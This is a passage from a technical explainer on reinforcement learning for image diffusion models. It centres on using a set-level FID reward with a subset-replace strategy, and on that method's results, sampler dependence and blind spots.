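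In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues also trained a small diffusion model on a mixture of Gaussians. GRPO collapsed to one of the high-reward modes even with a KL penalty, while TMPO covered all of them. But the optimum under a KL penalty depends on the penalty's strength, β, so one collapsed run does not show that GRPO would collapse at other strengths.

### Scoring a set of images at once

A different approach is to give the reward to a set of images, so that an image's value depends on what else the model draws. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, use the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble a collection of real ones. A vision network called Inception converts both sets into features. FID then compares their means, m, and covariance matrices, C:

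FID = ‖m_gen − m_real‖² + tr( C_gen + C_real − 2(C_gen C_real)^{1/2} ).

A lower FID is better. If a model draws only one kind of lion, its images may all look realistic, but their features will vary too little and the FID will rise.

FID normally requires about 50,000 images, far too many for each reward. It also gives the whole set one number, which says little about which images helped. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore use a subset-replace strategy:

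1. The model generates a reference set of 5,000 images, balanced across the classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.
2. The program replaces 50 of them at random with new images of the same classes.
3. It computes the FID between the updated set and 5,000 real images. All 50 new images receive the negative of this number as their reward.
4. It repeats this for other subsets, normalises the rewards across the batch, and trains on the best quarter of the samples.
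5. Every 10 training steps, it regenerates the reference set with the current model.

The reward is still a scalar, but the objective is no longer linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose half the real photographs show night scenes, and one feature is 1 for night and 0 for day. If the model generates night scenes with probability p, this feature contributes (p − 0.5)² to the first term of the FID. The incentive to generate more night scenes disappears at p = 0.5 and reverses above it, which does not happen when each image is rewarded separately.

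Each subset makes up only 1 per cent of the reference set, so the change in FID is roughly the sum of a separate contribution from each new image. For a few steps, training therefore resembles ordinary training with one score per image. But these scores depend on the rest of the set, so regenerating the set lowers the scores of the kinds of image that have become too common. If the set were never regenerated, the model could keep moving towards images that were rare at the start.

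Li, Xu and colleagues tested the method without a KL penalty on SiT-XL/2, a flow-based model that generates images from class labels. After 450 training steps, its FID had fallen from 8.30 to 5.77. A model trained on ImageReward until the score levelled off had an FID of 34.26, and its images varied little and contained strange rainbow patterns.

An FID improvement is weak evidence when FID is also the training reward. A better test is the same distance computed with DINOv2 features, which training did not use. That distance fell from 230 to 165. The results on variety were more mixed. Recall, the share of real images that lie within the range of the generated ones, fell by 3.5 per cent, while coverage, the share of real images with a generated image nearby, rose by 2.9 per cent. The method seems to have made individual images more realistic while preserving most of the model's variety.

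The improvement also depends on the sampler. Li, Xu and colleagues trained with a stochastic sampler, and the gains almost disappeared when they switched to the usual deterministic one. They therefore also tried using the reward to combine checkpoints. They averaged the weights of eight checkpoints from a model's pretraining and used reinforcement learning to choose how much each checkpoint should count. Exploration comes from randomness in choosing these eight numbers, so a deterministic sampler can generate the images. FID fell from 3.74 to 3.52 for EDM2-XS and from 2.57 to 2.52 for the larger EDM2-S.

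FID can also miss a lost mode, because it compares only means and covariances. Suppose real signs are dark (0), medium (0.5) or bright (1) in equal numbers. If a model draws half its signs with brightness of about 0.09 and half with about 0.91, the mean and variance match those of the real signs, so FID on that feature is zero even though the model draws no medium signs. It is harder for a model with a missing mode to match thousands of features at once, but FID pools all classes, so it still does not check that each class has the right variety.

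Unlike the other rewards, this one pulls the model towards a collection of real photographs, much as DDRL's data term does. It does not measure whether a sign is legible or whether people like the picture. The experiments cover only ImageNet classes, where every label comes with many real examples. For a prompt such as "a shop sign that says OPEN", someone would first have to choose which photographs the model's signs should resemble.
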